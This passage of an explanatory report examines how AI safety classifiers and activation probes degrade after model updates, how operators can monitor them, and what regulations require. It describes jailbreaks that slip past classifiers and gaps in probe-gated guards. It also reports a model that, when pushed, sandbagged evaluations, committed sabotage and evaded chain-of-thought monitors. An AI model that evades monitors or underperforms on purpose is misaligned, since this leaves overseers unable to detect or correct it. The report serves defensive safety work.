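In Leong's own tests, the software replaced empty answers with 1.0, or "unsafe", so 12 of 31 models at first appeared to flag every prompt. Leong then tested o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro directly. With a limit of 16 tokens, none of them returned a valid score for any of 100 prompts. With 500 tokens, each returned valid scores for 99 or 100 prompts and separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly. If the default had been 0, or "safe", the system would have let every attack through at the 16-token limit.

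Failures caused by intermediate token limits are harder to notice. For o3, half the answers to simple harmless prompts were valid at a limit of 46 tokens, but harmful prompts with adversarial suffixes needed 117 tokens to reach the same rate. At a limit of 80 tokens, Leong's fitted curve gives almost 100% valid scores for the harmless prompts, while only 13% of the harmful ones received a valid score. An operator who tested the limit only on ordinary questions would have found nothing wrong. The harmful prompts were also longer, so the difference may not be due to their harmfulness.

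The remedy is to store whether a score is valid separately from the score. The operator can then count invalid scores, retry those requests with a higher limit, and block or escalate any that still fail. The count needs its own alarm, because an unannounced update could make the model reason past a limit that used to be sufficient.

### Labelling live traffic

Measuring accuracy on live traffic requires labels, and harmful messages are rare. As calculated earlier, a paired check needs about 220 harmful examples to detect a 5-point loss of recall. If 1 message in 1,000 is harmful, finding 220 by random sampling means labelling about 220,000 messages. At 50 cents each, that costs $110,000. A service with 10,000 messages a day would take 22 days to receive that many, even if reviewers labelled every message.

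A language model could label all 220,000 messages for about $900, at the 0.4 cents per text that Răduță and colleagues report for Claude Opus 5. But if it wrongly labelled 1% of the harmless messages as harmful, people would have to sort about 2,200 false cases from the 220 real ones.

Score-stratified sampling reduces the work by labelling more of the messages with high scores. The operator divides the messages into bands by score, labels a random sample from each band, and estimates the total number of harmful messages as

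H = Σ N_b × (k_b / n_b),

where N_b is the number of messages in band b, n_b the number labelled and k_b the number of those that are harmful. In this made-up month of a million messages, the classifier flags everything at 0.5 or above and catches 80% of the harm.

| Score | Messages | Truly harmful | Labelled | Harmful messages expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or above | 10,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 80 |
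| 0.1 to 0.5 | 90,000 | 150 | 1,000 | 1.7 |
| Below 0.1 | 900,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.06 |

Labeling the 3,000 messages turns up about 82 harmful ones, compared with three in a simple random sample of the same size. This gives a good estimate of how many flagged messages are harmful.

The sample gives a poor estimate of recall, because harmful messages that the classifier confidently misses fall in the bottom band. The 1,000 messages labeled there would include no harmful ones 95% of the time, and recall would appear to be about 84%. Yet zero in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%, or 2,700 harmful messages in the band, which would put recall at 22%. If one of the 1,000 were harmful, it would represent 900 harmful messages, and estimated recall would drop to 43%.

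If a new jailbreak moved half of the 800 caught messages into the bottom band, true recall would fall from 80% to 40%. Reviewers who labeled 1,000 messages from that band would still have a 61% chance of finding no harmful ones. The number of harmful messages caught would fall by half, but the same drop could occur in a month with fewer harmful messages. To show with 95% confidence that the band contains no more than 100 harmful messages, reviewers would have to label about 27,000 messages and find none harmful, at a cost of $13,500.

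A second classifier can direct reviewers to likely misses. Leong gave GPT-4o mini 49 attack prompts that DeBERTa had scored as safe, and it scored 41 as harmful. It also flagged 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts. At Leong's price of 3.3 cents per 1,000 prompts, running it on all 900,000 messages in the bottom band would cost about $30. If the same rates held, it would flag about 42 of the 50 misses, along with about 6,300 harmless messages. Reviewing all the flagged messages would cost about $3,200, while finding 42 misses by random sampling would take about 756,000 labels.

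The rates may well be worse in practice. The suffixes were optimized against DeBERTa, so it is unsurprising that they did not fool a different model. Both models would give a low score to a disguised request that no classifier has learned to recognize. Detection also fell from 84% to 63% when the prompts were in Spanish. User complaints and regular red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful requests past the classifier, can reveal some of what both models miss.

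### How many alarms a team can handle

The number of false alarms per year is the number of checks per year multiplied by the false-alarm rate of each check. The costs below are based on an assumed one hour of an engineer's time per alarm, at $100.

| Monitoring | False-alarm rate per check | False alarms per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, daily | 1% | 4 | $400 |
| One monitor, hourly | 1% | 88 | $8,800 |
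| One monitor, hourly | 0.1% | 9 | $900 |
| Five monitors, hourly | 1% | 438 | $43,800 |

To limit a single hourly monitor to one false alarm a year, the false-alarm rate per check has to be about 0.01%. Such a strict threshold requires a long calibration period and makes the monitor slower to detect real changes. An alternative is to wait for two alarms in a row, which delays detection by another hour. If the checks were independent, this would reduce a 1% false-alarm rate to 0.01%, but windows that share messages tend to produce false alarms together.

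A false-alarm rate that looks low in a short test can still produce many alarms in use. Across Leong's four classifiers, 5.6% of the harmless 500-prompt streams raised an alarm. A service with 100,000 messages a day receives 200 such streams daily, so that rate would produce about 11 false alarms a day, or more than 4,000 a year. The operator should therefore calibrate the monitor over several weeks and set the threshold by the number of alarms the team can investigate.

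The hour per alarm also assumes that the engineer knows what to check. The quickest checks are looking at the share of invalid scores and replaying the fixed prompts, which take minutes. If both look normal, the traffic has probably changed, and a reviewer can read 50 recent messages from the part of the score range where the KS gap is largest. If those messages reflect a harmless new use of the product, the operator updates the reference. If the classifier misclassifies them, they become the first examples for the next test set.

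## What developers do and what rules ask for

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the clearest published example of a large developer following the second recommendation. It states that the company's activation classifiers are "trained and tuned separately for each model" because activation patterns differ between models. Google DeepMind and Anthropic described their production probes in January 2026, with much more detail about training, testing and cost.

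### Two probes in production

| | Gemini misuse probes | Constitutional Classifiers++ |
|---|---|---|
| Host model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Harm it screens for | Cyberattacks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| What the probe reads | The prompt, at one middle layer | The prompt and the reply, token by token |
| Second check | Gemini, with a written instruction to classify | A guard fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 |
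| Cost | Probe alone: under 1/10,000 of a language-model classifier | Whole system: about 1/40 of a single guard that reads everything |
| Refitting for a new host | Not discussed in the main text | Not discussed |

Kramár and colleagues trained the Gemini probes on 3,175 prompts, none of them long. They tested the probes on prompts unlike the training data, including published jailbreaks, attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories, and harmful requests buried in very long stretches of code. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99% of the buried requests. Fifty harmful tokens among 900,000 make up less than 0.01% of the average.

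The team selected a probe that scores every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest score, so harmless code elsewhere doesn't dilute the signal. It missed 3% of the buried attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. However, it missed 42% of the disguised attacks, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when used as the classifier. The overall error was 2.6% for the probe and 2.0% for Flash, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

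The linear probe may look worse than it should because the team tuned the training settings for larger probes. Its median AUC on a collection of public datasets was 0.81, compared with 0.94 for an ordinary logistic regression. Fitting the linear probe better would not remove the dilution, though.

The team also trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. This lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, but for one design the chosen version did slightly worse on the test than the median one. An operator who refits such a probe after an update should therefore train several and put the best one through the full release check. A regularized logistic regression has only one best solution, so it doesn't need to be trained from several starting points.

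Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic's probe works together with a text-level guard. The probe scores every conversation while the model is writing its reply. If the score crosses a threshold, the guard reads the exchange as well, and the final raw score is

s = 0.55 × s_probe + 0.45 × s_guard.

The team developed the probe on Claude Sonnet 4, using synthetic exchanges that a larger classifier had scored for harm. About a quarter of the available exchanges was enough to train it, and a probe that used all the layers outperformed probes that used fewer. Bakker and Louizos found that combining layers also made their angle-based probes more robust after fine-tuning, but nobody has shown that this holds for Anthropic's design.

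The production probe runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the team presumably trained a new one. They do not report how well the Sonnet 4 probe would have worked on Sonnet 4.5. That result would have shown how a frozen probe performs across successive frontier models, which the studies of frozen probes have not tested.

The paper reports that recomputing activations during training was faster than saving and reloading them. Its example model has 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, which comes to about 377 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision. Activations for 5,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens would fill about 1.9 terabytes, compared with 36 megabytes for one layer at one token of each of 5,000 prompts. An operator with this kind of probe would do better to keep the old model than to store its activations.

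To test the system against new attacks, Anthropic offered red-teamers up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all eight of its test questions. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of the questions. An earlier system with separate input and output guards had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a difference at least this favourable to the new one would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The host models also differed, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifier matters more than the host. The evidence that the new system uses less compute is much stronger than the evidence that it is more robust.

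Anthropic also ran the new system on live traffic for a month in a shadow deployment, which measures what a classifier would do before anyone relies on it. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. Such trials are useful because public test data can give the wrong rate. Two earlier systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of live traffic at thresholds that gave a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a public collection of conversations.

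### Confident scores get no second look

The third recommendation is not to rely on confidence alone, yet both developers use the probe's score to choose which cases a larger model checks. Kramár and colleagues tested using the probe alone for prompts with very high or very low scores, and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the rest. With 8% of prompts going to Flash, the error was lower than for either classifier alone, though the error bars are wide.

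As with labelling only uncertain cases, this lets through any harmful prompt that the probe confidently scores as harmless.

Anthropic's system has the same weakness. Suppose an exchange goes to the guard when the probe's raw score is above 0, and the system blocks the exchange when the final score is above 1. A harmful exchange scores 2 on the probe and 4 on the guard, for a final score of 2.9, so the system blocks it. An update to the host then lowers the probe's score by 3, to −1. The final score would still be 1.25, enough for a block, but the system never computes it because a probe score below 0 keeps the exchange from reaching the guard.

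The share of traffic that reaches the guard, about 5.5% in the shadow deployment, can serve as an alarm that needs no labels. Someone would probably notice a rise to 11%, because it would double the guard's workload, but a fall to 3% would save money and could easily go unnoticed, even though it might mean the probe was missing more harm.

An operator can partly close this gap by sending the guard a random 1% of the exchanges that the probe passed. This would add about 17% to the guard's workload. The guard would occasionally find a harmful exchange with a low probe score, and a rise in such cases after an update would be a reason to test the probe again.

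### What OpenAI repeats for each model

OpenAI first deployed activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. When the model's activations suggest that it is about to write something harmful, the system pauses output to the user while a separate check determines whether to block it.

For biological, chemical and cyber risks, activation classifiers also help choose which conversations go to a "safety reasoner", a language model that applies OpenAI's policy. An updated version of an older topical classifier also flags conversations, and a flag from any of these classifiers is enough to send a conversation to the reasoner. A failed activation classifier would therefore do less damage here than in Anthropic's system, where the probe alone controls which conversations reach the guard.

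OpenAI has not published a procedure for its policy of separate training. In the safeguards section, it does not say whether a new checkpoint of the same model counts as a new model, or how well the old classifiers would have worked on Astra. For GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released later in September 2026, OpenAI says it implemented "the same set of safeguards" as for their GPT-5.6 counterparts. Given its policy, this probably means the same design with newly trained activation classifiers, but the wording could also mean that OpenAI reused the old ones.

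Before releasing Astra, OpenAI also reran previously discovered jailbreaks against the model and its safeguards together and found no material regressions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February.

Testing the whole system shows whether the model and classifier together stop known attacks, but a better host model can hide a weaker classifier. Without its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks in a fixed test set, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The classifier figures in this table are invented, and the calculation assumes the classifier is equally likely to miss any attack that gets past the model.

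| | Attacks the model does not refuse | Of those, missed by the classifier | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 10% | 4.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | 50% | 4.3% |

The classifier's miss rate on the attacks that reach it is five times as high, but the attack success rate hardly changes. The decline in the classifier's performance would become obvious only when attackers found a way around the model's refusals. Each classifier therefore needs its own test. OpenAI tests its misuse monitors separately on difficult, expert-validated cases and describes its reasoning monitor's performance as comparable to GPT-5.5.

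### A monitor that a new model made less reliable

The Astra system card also reports that a text-level monitor became less dependable with a new host model. OpenAI uses such monitors to check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs of unauthorized behaviour. Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in this reasoning.

Astra was also better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought. When its chains of thought were between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, it followed instructions about how to reason, such as alternating upper- and lower-case letters, 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When researchers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected.

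The researchers had instructed the model to evade the monitors, so these tests do not show that the monitors missed harm in ordinary use. OpenAI also found that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. But the tests do show that retraining has a limit, because a monitor that reads only the model's reasoning cannot recover evidence the model leaves out of it. Duan's refitted probes recovered most of their accuracy because the signal was still in the activations.

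Monitors may work better with more input. In tests of GPT-6 Sol, monitors with access to the model's actions detected sabotage much better than monitors with access only to its reasoning.

Retraining also cannot fix faults in the surrounding software. Cunningham and colleagues found during development and red-teaming that infrastructure bugs could act as effective jailbreaks. They recommend testing the system end to end, because even a perfect classifier is useless if the software around it fails.

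### Anthropic's wider margins and fewer blocks

Developers also adjust classifiers for reasons unrelated to drift. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model had stronger cyber capabilities. The classifiers continued to block some harmless and borderline requests as a precaution. A wider margin makes sense even if a classifier is as accurate as before, because a missed request can do more damage when the model is better at carrying it out.

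Anthropic also changed what the classifiers should allow. Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, as Opus 5 already did. After a policy change like this, an operator's stored test prompts need new labels.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described cyber safeguards that enforced the same policy as those on Opus 5 and were "comparably robust" to those on Fable 5.1. The comparison implies that Anthropic revalidated the safeguards by testing them on the new model. Anthropic may have retrained the classifier or found that the existing one passed without changes.

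The next release shows how hard it is to judge a classifier by its number of blocks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cyber blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. The company says the safeguards are as robust as before.

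Suppose the older classifiers blocked 1,000 requests, of which 100 were harmful. A 55% fall leaves 450 blocks. These could include all 100 harmful requests, which would be a large improvement, or only 45, which would mean recall had fallen by more than half. Anthropic's claim about robustness therefore has to rest on tests with harmful requests, because the number of blocks is the same in both cases.

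### Monitoring duties in Europe and the United States

The main rules call for monitoring and, in some cases, renewed assessment after a change. None of the rules in the table requires a developer to retrain a classifier after every update.

| Rule or guidance | When it reaches a safety classifier | Monitoring | Renewed assessment | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | When the classifier is part of such a system | Required | Required after a substantial modification | Not required as such |
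| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | When it is a safeguard on a model with systemic risk | A commitment for signatories | When the case for acceptable risk weakens | Not required as such |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | When it is a component of an AI system | Recommended | Recommended at regular intervals | Left to the organization |
| FDA predetermined change control plan | When it is part of medical device software | As the plan specifies | Required by the plan for each change | Allowed within the plan |

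Article 72 of the EU AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. This is meant to show whether each system still meets the Act's requirements, which include accuracy and robustness. If a provider relies on a safety classifier to meet these requirements, the monitoring ought to detect a silent failure of the classifier. An ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system merely because it has a safety classifier.

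The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable models. Providers must assess and mitigate those risks, and can show that they do by following the voluntary Code of Practice. The Code's safety chapter includes monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs as examples of mitigations, which covers the kind of classifier OpenAI and Anthropic use. Signatories also commit to updating their risk assessment when something materially undermines it, such as further training that changes what the model can do. A broken classifier could also undermine the assessment if the developer had relied on the classifier to keep the risk acceptable.

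The framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary for companies. It recommends monitoring the behaviour of an AI system and its components in production, and planning for incidents and changes. An operator could follow it by replaying fixed prompts every day and repeating the release check after each update. The framework does not set a maximum loss of recall or a schedule for refitting a probe.

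### Retraining with approval in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more specific procedure for medical software. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new authorization before significantly changing a device. With a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews certain future changes in advance, and the manufacturer can make them without a new submission.

The plan has three parts:

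- **Description of modifications:** which changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release the new version, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand.
- **Impact assessment:** what benefits and risks the changes bring, and how the protocol controls the risks.

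If a retrained version fails the criteria, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. A change the plan does not describe, such as using the software to diagnose a different disease, generally needs a new submission.

The AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not require a new assessment.

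An operator could write a plan of this kind for an activation probe. The description might allow a refit on stored, labelled prompts after any fine-tune of the same base model, but not a new list of forbidden topics. The protocol might require resetting the threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate, an upper confidence limit below 5 percentage points on the loss of recall, and a week in shadow deployment. Engineers could then refit the probe after every weekly update without asking for approval, but they would have to go back to the people who approved the plan if the host model were newly pretrained.
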